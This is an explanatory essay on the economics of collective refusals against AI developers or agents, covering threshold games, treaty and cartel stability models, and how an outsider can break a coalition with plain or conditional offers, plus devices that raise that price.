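# Treaty and contract devices that make a collective refusal self-enforcing

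## Why does a refusal that everyone wants fall apart?

A refusal coalition is a group whose members agree to withhold something another party wants. Strikers withhold labour, boycotting consumers withhold their business, and states in an embargo withhold goods or market access. Social scientists treat all of these as collective action problems, in which people must be persuaded to make a sacrifice for a result they will share. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. AI systems and the companies that build them need data, chips, labour, customers and legal permission, and the people, firms or states that provide these may want to withhold them together.

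Often no court or police force can enforce such a group's agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it given what the others do. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, described the two-party case. No third party decides whether someone has broken the terms or sets damages, and the injured side can only end the agreement. Each party therefore weighs the gain from a breach against the future benefits it would lose. States are in this position when they sign a treaty that nobody can enforce, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties gain little when many countries are involved.

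### Who is on the other side

The most familiar opponent of a collective refusal is an AI developer. Users can stage a "data strike" by withholding data a company wants for training. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) treats this as one of several ways users can jointly steer a model. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) points out that one person's refusal of consent does not change how a company collects data. The developer's staff could also refuse, though *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) found little research on what workers inside AI laboratories might do together.

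The opponent may also be an AI agent, software that pursues a goal over many steps, usually for a firm or a person, and may be able to spend money. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a platform launched in February 2026 where agents can offer people money for tasks. One job paid $70 for holding a sign in Budapest for two hours. A researcher who examined 779 listings found that 676 were labelled as posted by a human and only 72 by an agent, though nobody can verify the labels from public data. So this is still mostly people hiring people, some of them with an agent's help. But a platform through which agents can approach strangers one at a time and offer them money already exists, and RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises escrow, in which an intermediary holds the payment.

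An agent acting on its own account would be a further step. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reported on a blockchain network where autonomous software settles small payments and builds a reputation without human involvement. This does not by itself give the agent its own money or its own purposes for spending it.

### A strike in a German shop

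In October 2015 a German retailer that expected the union ver.di to call a strike posted a notice offering €200 a day on top of wages to employees who worked through any strike that seriously threatened sales. The store manager would record who had worked. In November the retailer renewed the offer at €100. One full-time sales assistant earned €1,480 a month, or roughly €70 per working day, so the first offer added nearly three days' pay for each day worked. The assistant still struck on nine days between October and April, then sued for the premiums and lost. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled in *1 AZR 287/17* (2018) that an employer may in principle answer a strike with such payments.

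A striker who took the money would have been a defector, which here means anyone who leaves or breaks a refusal, whether or not they are paid to. The premium was a private offer, a benefit promised to a member for defecting that the other members do not share. A private offer need not be secret; this retailer pinned its offer to a wall. A free-rider enjoys the result of the refusal without giving anything up for it, like a colleague who works through the strike and later draws the higher wage it won.

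Strikes like this one can collapse for three reasons, which are easy to confuse because in each case people turn up for work. One worker may want to strike but fear losing pay for nothing because she expects too few colleagues to join. Another may stay at the till because he is quite sure the strike will succeed without him. A third may simply prefer the €200. Fear, free-riding and buying off respond to different remedies.

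After the first notice went up, the union struck the shop on ten days. Despite the offer, the assistant joined the strike on nine of them, passing up €1,000 in premiums, and spent the tenth at a training course for works council members. People have reasons to stay loyal to colleagues that a wage calculation leaves out. The models below also leave out these reasons, so they describe material incentives but are a poor guide to what any particular person will do.

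### Olson's account

The classic treatment of the problem, Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is mostly about free-riding. Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a common interest, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it, unless someone coerces them or rewards them separately for taking part. A union ordinarily cannot withhold a wage rise from non-members, and one worker's effort makes no noticeable difference to whether the rise comes. The problem is worse during a strike, when strikers earn nothing and those who keep working earn at least as much as before because labour has become scarcer. Olson concluded that "all the economic incentives" favour crossing the picket line.

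Small groups have better prospects of acting together. Olson (2008) pointed out in a later summary, *Collective Action*, that a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Members of a small group can also see how they affect one another, which gives them a reason to bargain.

Olson's remedy for large groups was the "selective incentive", a reward or punishment that depends on whether a person did their share. Unions have offered insurance only to members, and have used picket lines and the closed shop, a rule that only union members may work in a given plant. Olson thought unions held together mainly through this kind of coercion, but he acknowledged that workers have to organise before they have an organisation that can coerce anyone. A refusal coalition cannot begin with coercion if it is just forming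 or if its members are sovereign states.

### Ten people and a threshold of seven

In a small example, ten people each hold something AI agents need, such as a data set, a permit or a skill. The refusal succeeds if at least seven of them withhold it. If it succeeds, each of the ten gains 100, including those who didn't withhold. Each person who withholds loses 20, whether or not the refusal succeeds.

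This is a threshold game of the type that Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, give union activity and international environmental agreements as instances of the problem it captures. The outcomes are these:

| Number refusing | Each refuser gets | Each of the others gets | Total for the ten | Who would gain by switching alone |
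|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| 1 to 5 | −20 | 0 | −20 to −100 | Every refuser |
| 6 | −20 | 0 | −120 | Everyone |
| 7 | 80 | 100 | 860 | Nobody |
| 8 or 9 | 80 | 100 | 840 or 820 | Every refuser |
| 10 | 80 | – | 800 | Every refuser |

The last column marks the Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices in which no single person can do better by changing only their own. If nobody refuses, everyone stays at zero, because a lone refuser would lose 20 and achieve nothing. Exactly seven people refusing is also an equilibrium, because a refuser who left would make the effort fail and would drop from 80 to 0, while an outsider who joined would drop from 100 to 80.

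With ten refusers, everyone has 80, but any one person could leave and collect 100 without ending the refusal. The same temptation exists with nine or eight. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, state more generally that whenever the threshold is above one and below the size of the group, universal abstention is an equilibrium and universal participation is not.

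Each of the seven has a selfish reason to stay because each is decisive, meaning the refusal would fail if that member alone left. With eight or more refusers, nobody is decisive. Spare members protect the refusal against an accident, but they also remove each member's selfish reason to stay.

Seven refusers is also the best number for the group, since an eighth would spend 20 and change nothing. That outcome would hold once reached, provided nobody outside interferes. Reaching it is harder, because there are 120 ways to choose seven people out of ten, and each of the ten would rather be among the three who get 100.

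Suppose they cannot agree on which seven will refuse, so each has to guess what the others will do. Refusing changes the result only if exactly six of the other nine refuse. It then brings the refuser 100, but it costs 20 whatever the others do, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that exactly six others refuse is above one in five. If each of the others refuses independently with probability *p*, Nöldeke and Peña's formula gives that chance as 84*p*⁶(1−*p*)³. It exceeds one in five only when *p* is between about 54% and 78%.

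A person who thinks each of the others is less than 54% likely to refuse stays out for fear that the refusal will fail. Someone who puts that likelihood above 78% free-rides, because the refusal looks likely enough to succeed without them. If all ten behave alike, the best they can do under these conditions is to each refuse with a probability of about 78%. The refusal then still fails about 16% of the time, even though all ten want it to succeed and nobody has offered them money.

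### Why one cure does not serve for all three

The obvious remedy for the fear that too few others will refuse is a refund. If fewer than seven people refuse, those who did get their 20 back. In the example, this removes the lower limit, so a person no longer needs to be confident in the others before joining. The upper limit rises only from about 78% to about 80%, because a refund is no use to someone who already expects the refusal to succeed.

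*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) compared two devices in laboratory experiments. Some groups had a money-back guarantee, which protected contributors if the effort failed. Others had a "fair share" rule, which required everyone to pay if it succeeded. Across three replications, the guarantee did no better than having no device, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly. Dawes and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a guarantee makes people expect success, which tempts them to free-ride. Data on subjects' expectations of one another gave that explanation some support, though Dawes and colleagues thought motives mattered as well.

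Other experiments offer more favorable evidence on refunds. List and Lucking-Riley (2002) cite work by Bagnoli and McKee in 1991 in which groups playing with a refund rule reached the efficient result. Every group had the refund, however, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without it. It would be too strong to say that refunds fail, but the 1986 result does establish that removing the fear of wasted effort is not always enough. The rule that worked relied on an experimenter who could make people pay, and a self-enforcing agreement has no one in that role.

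Preventing free-riding can increase the fear that too few others will refuse. If the refusal needed all ten people instead of seven, nobody could free-ride, because any one person could make it fail. But each person would have to count on all nine others, and refusing would be worthwhile only if each of them were at least 84% likely to refuse, compared with 54% when seven were enough.

A better-organised group can partly handle both. Battaglini and Palfrey study a scheme in which the organiser first asks who is willing to take part. If too few volunteer, the organiser calls the action off, and nobody loses anything by having volunteered. If enough do, a lottery picks exactly the number required, so each person picked knows the action will fail without them. Some free-riding remains, because people can decline to volunteer and hope that others come forward. But Battaglini and Palfrey prove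 that, for large groups, the scheme is close to the best an organisation can do without payments or coercion.

Now let an outsider in. Seven people have been through the lottery, and each expects 80. An offer of 81 to any one of them makes defecting the better choice, and the other six are left paying 20 each for nothing unless one of the three bystanders steps in quickly. Making every member decisive was what stopped them drifting away, and it also means that the buyer may need only one of them. (An offer whose size depends on what the other members do can come cheaper still.)

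Banning private offers would not solve the refusal's other problems. In the German case, a lower court had considered the first premium unlawful. If that view had prevailed, the shop's employees would have lost the prospect of an extra €200, but they would still have had an ordinary day's wage as a reason to work, and any doubts they had about their colleagues would have remained.

### Four devices

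Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, distinguishes getting parties to join a treaty from getting them to comply once they have joined. Two common devices mainly affect the decision to join. A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from binding anyone until a stated number or share of parties has joined. An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign by a set date. Some versions also pay signers a refund bonus if too few sign.

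Two more devices penalize staying outside the agreement or leaving it. A non-party trade measure requires members to restrict trade with non-members. A forfeitable deposit is money or property that a member hands over in advance and loses by defecting.

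## How large a coalition can hold with no enforcement?

How much a refusal needs those devices depends on how large a coalition would hold without them. The example of the ten people assumed a threshold of seven. Often there is no fixed threshold, and the members decide for themselves whether refusing is still worthwhile after one of them has left. Economists use a standard method, taken from the study of cartels, to work out what size of coalition will hold under these conditions.

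### A test from cartel theory

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel to raise the price. The cartel's members hold back output. The other firms sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they always earn more than the members do. One might expect every member to leave, but a departure makes the price fall, and the leaver may earn less outside a smaller cartel than it did inside a larger one.

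A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, after allowing for the effect on the price. It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A stable coalition meets both conditions.

With a finite number of firms, at least one stable cartel always exists. To prove it, d'Aspremont and colleagues start with no cartel and let firms join one at a time as long as joining raises the joiner's profit. The process ends when no outsider wants to join or none is left. The last firm to join gained by doing so, and since all the firms are identical, no other member wants to leave. If the firms are infinitely many and infinitely small, no cartel is stable, because a firm that leaves has no effect on the price and earns an outsider's higher profit. In their one numerical example, three is the only stable cartel size for any industry with more than three firms.

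In the early 1990s, Carraro and Siniscalco, and Barrett, applied this kind of reasoning to environmental treaties, with countries in place of firms and emission cuts in place of output cuts. A collective refusal has the same structure because its members hold something back and outsiders share the result.

### When each refusal adds the same amount

In the simplest version, each person who refuses gives everyone in the group, themselves included, a benefit *b* and bears a cost *c*. The cost is larger than the benefit, so nobody refuses alone. If *k* people refuse, each of them gets *kb* − *c* and everyone else gets *kb*. The members of a coalition decide together and refuse only if their total benefit is at least their total cost, which requires *kb* to be at least *c*.

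The stable size is then the smallest whole number *k* for which *kb* is at least *c*. Kolstad (2003) proves this in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* for countries that choose whether to pollute.

With 20 people, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, the stable size is four. Each of the four gets 0.5, and each of the other sixteen gets 4. If one of the four left, the remaining three would each lose 3.5 to gain 3, so they would stop refusing, and the one who left would go from 0.5 to 0. A fifth person who joined would go from 4 to 1.5. The 20 people together gain 66, compared with 330 if all of them refused.

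The four don't need to write down the threat that holds them together. If one left, the other three would stop because stopping would be best for them, and each member can work that out. But, as with the ten people, the four still have to find each other, and forming no coalition is also a stable outcome.

Now suppose an outsider privately offers *g* to each of the 20, and anyone who does not refuse collects it. A member who refuses now loses *g* as well as *c*, so the stable size becomes the smallest *k* for which *kb* is at least *c* + *g*. The table assumes that members refuse if the two are equal.

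| Offer to each person | Stable number refusing | Each refuser gets | Each of the others gets | Outsider pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.5 | 16 | 60 |
| 12 | 16 | 12.5 | 28 | 48 |
| 16.5 | 20 | 16.5 | – | 0 |
| 17 | None | – | 17 | 340 |

Oddly, a larger offer produces a larger coalition, until the offer is so large that no coalition forms. When there is more money to turn down, more parties must refuse it to make refusing worthwhile, and each of them is still decisive. Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* that costs have the same odd effect in this model, so making it cheaper to cut pollution can shrink the treaty and leave the world worse off.

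An outsider who has to treat everyone alike can rule out every coalition only by offering each person more than 16.5, which is what each would get if all 20 refused. The 20 therefore do better by accepting such an offer than by refusing together.

This offers limited reassurance, because the table lists sizes that would hold once reached, and a coalition may not reach them. If four people are already refusing when an offer of 6 arrives, all four stop refusing, since each was getting only 0.5. A new coalition would need ten people to commit at about the same time. The outsider can also make different offers to different people, as with the offer of 81 to one of the seven.

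### Why the usual answer is two or three

Much of the treaty literature finds a smaller number, because countries in those models choose how much to cut, and each member has to cut more as the coalition grows. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) gives an example. With suitable units, if a country cuts *x* more than it would on its own, it lowers its own payoff by *x*²/2 and raises every other country's by *x*. If a coalition of *m* countries maximises its members' joint payoff, each member makes an extra cut of *m* − 1 units, because its cut helps *m* − 1 other members.

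A member that leaves a coalition of *m* saves (*m* − 1)²/2. But each of the remaining *m* − 1 members then cuts one unit less, so the leaver loses *m* − 1. In a coalition of two, leaving saves 0.5 and loses 1. With three members it saves 2 and loses 2, so members are just willing to stay. With four it saves 4.5 and loses 3, so a member leaves.

Changing the cost of cutting pollution or the damage it causes does not change this result, because both sides of the comparison change in proportion. With 20 countries, a coalition of three yields a total gain of 108, while full cooperation would yield 3,610.

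The ceiling of three depends on the model's details, though. Carraro and Siniscalco found it in 1993 by assuming that members and outsiders choose their emissions at the same time. Kolstad notes that their model allows any size up to the whole group if the coalition moves first. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, in *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2006), solved a model in which the coalition moves first and got only two, three or four members. Rubio and Ulph replied the same year that the coalitions were this small because the model was restricted so that no country's emissions ever fall to zero. When they allowed emissions to reach zero but not go below it, large coalitions were possible again.

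That technical point matters for refusals because nobody can withhold more than they have. In Harstad's example, the burden on each member grows with the coalition, which drives the fourth member out. But someone who withholds a permit or a data set bears much the same burden whether three others or thirty do so. For an all-or-nothing refusal, the ratio of *c* to *b* is therefore a better guide to how large a coalition can hold than the three-member limit.

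Karp and Simon explain the small numbers more generally. A country that joins a coalition loses by raising its own effort to the members' level, and gains because the other members then raise theirs. If marginal costs rise at a steady or increasing rate, and benefits are proportional to total cuts, the loss outweighs the gain beyond three members. If marginal costs level off over some range, one new member can prompt a large increase in everyone's effort, and a coalition of any size can be stable. Nearly all earlier modellers had chosen cost functions that ruled this out. The additive model is an extreme case of such an increase, since the fourth person to join moves the other three from no refusal to full refusal.

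### Large coalitions, small gains

Barrett's best-known finding is that large coalitions form mainly when cooperation gains little. The additive model shows this with *b* still at 1 and a group of 20. If refusing costs 1.5, universal refusal would give each person 18.5, but the stable size is two. If it costs 19.5, a coalition of all 20 is stable, and each member gains 0.5. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives an example in which 150 countries can sustain full cooperation at a cost of 149 each, for a benefit of 150.

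Kolstad calls this result depressing and concludes that the coalition doesn't help much either way. That seems too strong for costs in the middle of the range. At a cost of 9.5, the stable coalition has ten members and captures 105 of a possible 210. In this model, the share captured always equals the share of people who refuse. The coalition therefore does badly when refusing costs each member little but is very valuable to the group, because a handful of people find it worth doing on their own and everybody else can leave it to them.

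### Can the members punish a defector?

In the cases so far, each person decides once. Most refusals go on for some time, so the members can respond to a defection. The simplest plan is for everyone to refuse until somebody defects and then never refuse again. Game theorists call this the grim strategy.

In the example with 20 people and a cost of 3.5, a member who keeps refusing gets 16.5 in every round, while a defector gets 19 once and nothing afterwards. Staying is better for anyone who values the next round at more than about 13% of the present one. A one-off private offer of 6 for defecting raises that threshold to 34%, which is still fairly low. By this calculation, all 20 could refuse indefinitely.

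Barrett objects that the threat is not believable. Once someone has defected, all 20 would do better to forget the defection and start again, and since they can talk to one another, they would. Barrett therefore requires an agreement to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the members who are supposed to carry out a punishment would not prefer to call it off.

A strategy called "Getting-Even" can meet this requirement. The defector has to refuse alone for one round while the others stop refusing. Each of the others gets 1 in that round from the defector's refusal. If they forgave the defector instead, a group of four would get 0.5 each, so they carry out the punishment. A group of five would get 1.5 each by forgiving, so their threat to punish isn't credible. The limit is therefore four, the same as when people decide only once. Barrett proves that the two limits coincide whenever one more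 refuser is worth as much to those who refuse as to those who don't. The need to deter free-riders is then what limits the coalition's size, and a coalition that can deter them needs nothing more to secure compliance.

*Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) is much more hopeful. It proves that an efficient climate agreement can always be made renegotiation-proof, in a weaker sense of the term, if countries are patient enough. One way is to let only a few members punish a defector. Suppose that after a defection three of the 20 members stop refusing for one round, while the defector and the other sixteen refuse. The three get 17 each instead of 16.5, so they have no wish to call off the punishment. The defector gained 2.5 by defecting and now loses 3, so all 20 will keep refusing if they value the next round at more than five-sixths of the present one.

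Barrett had considered punishment by a few members and rejected it, because the members who suffer from it could pay the punishers to stop. In the example, the sixteen would lose 3 each, and the three punishers would stop for slightly more than 0.5 each. The larger coalition therefore depends on members being unable to strike such bargains, and people who managed to negotiate a joint refusal probably can.

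In these models, a coalition can punish a defector only by no longer cooperating. This creates a problem for refusals that climate treaties do not have, because a refusal coalition that stops cooperating gives the other side what it wants. If members of a group withholding data from an AI developer punished a defector this way, they would be giving the developer their data too.

### What a leaver expects to happen next

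In Harstad's three-country example, a country that leaves can expect the others to continue with slightly less ambition. Several economists have obtained larger coalitions by changing that expectation.

After one member leaves, others may follow. Harstad describes what happens if countries foresee this and cannot rejoin after leaving. A coalition of three is still stable, and a coalition of four is still unstable. But if a member left a coalition of five, the remaining four would shrink to three. That member gets 8 by staying and would get 6 as an outsider to a coalition of three, so it stays. A coalition of eight is stable for the same reason, and Harstad's list of stable sizes goes up to 20.

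The remaining members could also put off signing when they are one member short and try again in the next period, as Kováč and Schmidt (2019) allow in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, any coalition size from four to thirteen is stable if people value the next period at 90% of the present one. All 20 countries can hold together if that figure is above about 94%. The size that forms depends on what everyone expects, and four remains possible.

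Kováč and Schmidt assume, however, that an agreement binds its members permanently once they sign. They argue that this assumption isn't essential, because members who dissolved the agreement would only face the same negotiation again after a delay. This argument covers a joint decision to dissolve the agreement, but not a single member who quietly takes somebody's money after signing, and a collective refusal has no enforcer to stop that member.

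Battaglini and Harstad (2012), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found a way to punish countries for staying out that members would carry out in their own interest. In their model, countries agree on emissions but not on how much to invest in green technology. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will press it for deeper cuts at the next negotiation. Countries foresee this and invest little when a negotiation is near. A full coalition avoids the problem by signing a long agreement. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement in the hope that it joins later, and the resulting drop in investment hurts that country too. Large coalitions can therefore be stable, but only when investment costs are neither too low nor too high. The closest equivalent in a collective refusal would be members who invest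 in doing without the other side's money only if they expect the refusal to last.

The coalition can also ask less of its members. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022), each member gives the others' interests less weight than its own. Undemanding agreements attract more members and, in this model, produce higher welfare overall despite breaking up sooner. In Harstad's example, if each of 20 countries gives the others a tenth of the weight it gives itself, each cuts 1.9 units instead of 19, and none wants to leave. The total gain is about 686, more than six times what the ambitious coalition of three achieves. A refusal coalition could similarly withhold only its newest data, or only the permits that matter most.

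### Which assumptions fit a refusal

All the pessimistic models assume that outsiders enjoy the full benefit of the refusal. This is realistic if the refusal is meant to change how an AI company treats everybody. If the company gives a concession, such as a licence fee for data, only to those who held out, outsiders have little to free-ride on. The remaining dangers are that members give in out of fear or that the company buys them off.

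The assumption that every refuser adds the same amount is harder to defend. If one chip maker keeps selling, it may be able to meet much of the demand, so the last refusal adds far more than the first. This looks more like the example of the ten people with a threshold. Members also differ in size, though the models mostly treat them as identical, and a supplier large enough to gain from refusing alone doesn't need a coalition.

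The additive model has a different weakness when the group is very large. Suppose refusing to share data costs each person $1 and gives every other person a thousandth of a cent. The formula gives a stable coalition of 100,000, but it assumes that if one person left, the other 99,999 would notice and all give up, which is absurd. If they would carry on regardless, nobody's refusal is decisive and everyone has a reason to leave, as in the cartel of infinitely small firms. The formula is believable for a few chip makers or a dozen governments that watch one another closely. Larger groups would need a rule that ties the refusal to a head count, such as a minimum-participation clause.

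Finally, these models include no opponent trying to break up the coalition. In them, a country leaves a climate treaty because leaving saves it money, and no outsider looks for the member that would leave for the least money.

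## How can an outsider buy a coalition apart, and at what price?

An outsider who can make a different offer to each member does not have to compensate the whole group for what it loses. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) gives a general theory of cases where one party makes deals with many people and each deal changes what the others stand to gain. The theory applies to collective refusals because a member who accepts an offer makes refusing less worthwhile for everyone who stays.

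The earlier example can put prices on this: ten people need seven refusers, each refuser pays 20, and success brings all ten 100.

### What plain offers cost

A plain offer pays someone for defecting, whatever the others do. One offer of 81 is enough to break a coalition of exactly seven refusers if nobody can replace the defector. If the three bystanders can step in, the buyer has to keep four of the ten out, which costs just over 320. When the buyer makes all its offers at once, nothing less is certain to work, because with only three people bought, the other seven could still refuse together and none of them would want to leave. A buyer who had to offer everyone the same terms would pay all ten, 800 in total.

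The six people who received no offer also stop refusing, since six are too few to succeed. Segal (2003) analysed this pattern, known as divide and conquer, in *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities*. The buyer makes one offer worth accepting even if nobody else sells. Each sale then weakens the alternative for those who remain, so they settle for less. In the ten-person example, the price falls abruptly from 80 each for four people to nothing for the other six.

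Members' doubts about whether their refusal will be decisive lower the price further. A member who puts the chance of being decisive at *q* expects to gain 100*q* − 20 by refusing, and so will accept any offer above that. If she thinks it equally likely that exactly six others will hold firm and that another member has already sold, *q* is 0.5 and she will take 31. Rumours of defection therefore save the buyer money, but a buyer who wants certainty has to budget for members who don't believe them. *Buying Voters with Uncertain Instrumental Preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) looks for the cheapest bribes that guarantee the buyer's result when voters' preferences are uncertain.

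### Approaching people one at a time

In the best-known application, a monopolist wants to keep a rival out of its market. The rival can cover its fixed costs only if enough customers are free to buy from it, so the monopolist asks customers to sign exclusive contracts. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) argued in *Naked Exclusion* that customers may sign for almost nothing. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects the rival to stay out, and so gains nothing by refusing.

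That argument depends on each customer expecting the others to accept the monopolist's offer. Segal and Whinston (2000), in *Naked Exclusion: Comment*, showed that the monopolist can often succeed even without that expectation. It can pay some customers well and the rest nothing, or approach customers one after another, which costs it even less.

The ten-person example shows why sequence matters. Suppose the buyer approaches people one by one, each sale is final, and everyone knows the buyer would spend a little over 400 if it had to. That is enough to buy any four people outright, because nobody can gain more than 100 from the refusal.

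The first person approached knows that if she declines, the buyer will still get its four from the other nine. She would then get nothing, so she accepts a token payment. The next three reason the same way, and the buyer ends the refusal with four token payments. It never spends the 400, but people must know that it has the money and is willing to spend it. If they thought the buyer would stop after one or two rejections, declining might be worth the risk.

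### Members who coordinate perfectly

*Contracts and Externalities: How Things Fall Apart* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) examines whether a well-organised group can avoid being bought apart. In its model, each person who has not signed with the buyer does better the more others have not signed either. The model assumes that people who receive offers at the same time will decline together whenever doing so would make them all better off.

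The buyer still wins. When it cannot return to someone who has turned it down, it first makes good but unequal offers to several people at once. It then approaches the rest one at a time and offers far less, close to what a person would get as the only one left.

Suppose, for example, that ten suppliers each earn 10 for every supplier still independent, so each earns 100 at the start and a lone survivor would earn 10. The buyer can afford to buy out six suppliers one by one, but not seven. It therefore has to buy four at once first, and it offers them slightly more than 100, 90, 80 and 70.

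If all four declined, each would earn 100, so the one with the best offer prefers to sell. If the other three declined together, each would earn only 90, so the one offered just over 90 prefers to sell. The same reasoning applies to the last two, so every group that might decline together contains someone who would rather accept.

The buyer then makes offers to the other six one at a time. Each expects the rest to sell and leave them alone, so each will accept anything above 10. The buyer pays about 400 in total to members who were earning 1,000 between them. The four early sellers lose little, while the six late ones lose nearly everything. Members who foresee this will want to be among the first the buyer approaches, which weakens their solidarity.

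Genicot and Ray find that many outcomes are possible if the buyer can come back to people who declined. In some, the group holds out for a while, but it always gives in after a finite time.

### An offer that costs almost nothing

Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, considered a buyer who can make each payment depend on how everyone votes. Three neighbours own a green space, and a developer wants it for a very low price. The sale needs two votes out of three, and each neighbour would lose heavily from it. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies in bribes.

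The same conditional offer works on the seven refusers. The buyer promises each of them 81 for defecting if the other six are still refusing, and 1 if anyone else has defected. Each member then has two cases to consider:

- If the other six hold firm, refusing is worth 80 and defecting is worth 81.
- If someone else has defected, the refusal has already failed. Refusing loses 20 and defecting gains 1.

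Defecting is better in both cases, so a member doesn't need to guess what the others will do or know what they were promised. All seven defect, and the refusal would have failed even if any one of them had held out. So nobody was decisive, and the buyer owes 7 in total. The ten people lose the 860 that the refusal would have brought them.

The buyer needs to make offers to only two of the seven, because each defector makes the other's departure indecisive, and the remaining five give up once refusal is pointless. To stop the three bystanders from taking the defectors' places, the buyer can make the offer to any five of the ten and define "decisive" as staying out when exactly six others refuse.

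Discussion among the members does not help. They can all see that they would be better off if everyone refused, and they can promise one another to refuse, but each still gains by breaking the promise.

In Dal Bó's model, the method works for committees of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. For a refusal, unanimity means that the buyer needs everyone to give in. The table varies how many of the ten people must refuse for the refusal to succeed, and keeps the payoffs the same. The buyer makes all its offers at once, and each 80 stands for slightly more than 80.

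| Refusers needed | People the buyer must keep out | Cost with plain offers | Cost with conditional offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 80 | Almost nothing |
| 7 | 4 | 320 | Almost nothing |
| 4 | 7 | 560 | Almost nothing |
| 2 | 9 | 720 | Almost nothing |
| 1 | 10 | 800 | 800 |

In the last row, one person can keep the refusal going alone, just as any official can block a permit that needs ten signatures. If all ten give in, each was decisive, because any one of them could have saved the refusal by holding out, so the buyer owes each of them 80. In every other row, the buyer can get at least one more defection than it needs, and then nobody is decisive.

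Spare members are the natural protection against a buyer who makes plain offers, because each one adds 80 to the buyer's bill. If the offers are conditional, spare members add nothing to the bill unless the buyer needs every member.

### How realistic is a price of zero?

This example favors the buyer by assuming that it can observe what every member does and that the members believe it would pay 81 if it had to. Dal Bó justifies the second assumption by supposing that the buyer deals with many committees over the years and wants a reputation for keeping its word. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000) found that a buyer whose promises are less credible may lose influence, and that a buyer may spend less on bribes if the committee overestimates the buyer's wealth. A buyer also has to explain and monitor a separate contract for every member, which is laborious for people but probably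 less so for AI agents.

The model has only one buyer. Costless capture disappears if a rival bids to keep the coalition together, but Dal Bó notes that it can survive if entering the contest costs the rival even a little.

The real-world evidence is indirect. Dal Bó cites research by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder in which certain American interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they had spent. Costless capture could explain such a ratio, but so could legislators who already agreed with the groups, or favours that had little to do with the spending. The calculation is best read as a warning that a coalition's total stake is a poor guide to the price of breaking it up.

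### Three ways to raise the price

Dal Bó found three kinds of protection, all of which exist in some form in real committees.

**Personal accountability.** The conditional offer is cheap because members lose nothing by defecting if their defection doesn't change the outcome. That is no longer true if defecting would lose them something whatever the outcome, such as their self-respect, their colleagues' trust or an elected seat.

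If each of the seven refusers would personally lose 50 by defecting, the buyer has to promise 131 to a lone defector and 31 to one who defects along with others. Two offers are still enough, but both members collect 31, so breaking the refusal costs the buyer 62 instead of almost nothing. The first 20 of the personal loss gives no protection, because it only cancels what a defector saves by no longer refusing. If the personal loss is above 120, the buyer pays less by buying a single member outright for 80 plus the loss.

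The German sales assistant who passed up €1,000 in strike premiums may have felt a loss of this kind. Small groups whose members know one another can probably rely on it more than large, anonymous groups can.

**Agreement among the members.** If members can sign a binding contract before the buyer arrives, they can require anyone who defects to pay those who stay. They can set this payment as high as they like, and the higher it is, the more the buyer must pay. But the contract requires money and an enforcer, unless a deposit paid in advance can replace the enforcer. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly fill the enforcer's role for legislators, since a party can discipline members who break a deal.

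A committee without money or an enforcer can protect itself by changing its voting rule. After hearing the buyer's offers, the members vote secretly on whether to require unanimous approval for the buyer's proposal. If one member's vote decides that question, keeping the existing rule would let the buyer capture the committee at no cost, and requiring unanimity would prevent this, so every member has reason to vote for the change.

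The buyer can respond by paying members to block the change. If the change needs everyone's consent, fully compensating one member is enough. If any single member can bring it about, the buyer must compensate them all and will succeed only if it gains more than they lose. Dal Bó points out that a real committee in which anyone could demand unanimity would also reject many proposals that most of its members wanted.

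This protection works better when the members hold an asset jointly than when each holds its own part. Seven companies that put their data in a common pool can agree that nobody may license the pool without all seven signatures. If each company keeps its own data, a vote cannot give them the same protection, because any one of them can still hand over its share.

**Limits on what payments can depend on.** To make conditional offers, the buyer must know what each member did. If votes are secret, it can pay only according to the collective result. Dal Bó shows that the buyer must then fully compensate as many members as it needs votes. The same holds if the buyer can observe each vote but cannot make one member's payment depend on how another votes.

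A secret ballot hides a defector from the buyer but also from colleagues, which weakens accountability. In Dal Bó's committee of three, secrecy protects better than open voting when a member's personal loss from voting the wrong way is less than twice the member's stake in the outcome. Above that level, the buyer must pay just as much under open voting, and constituents can remove members who sold their votes.

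Refusals are hard to hide from the buyer, because a company that receives a data set or a shipment of chips usually knows who supplied it. The members could try to hide how many others have defected, but the buyer has a strong incentive to publish the defectors' names.

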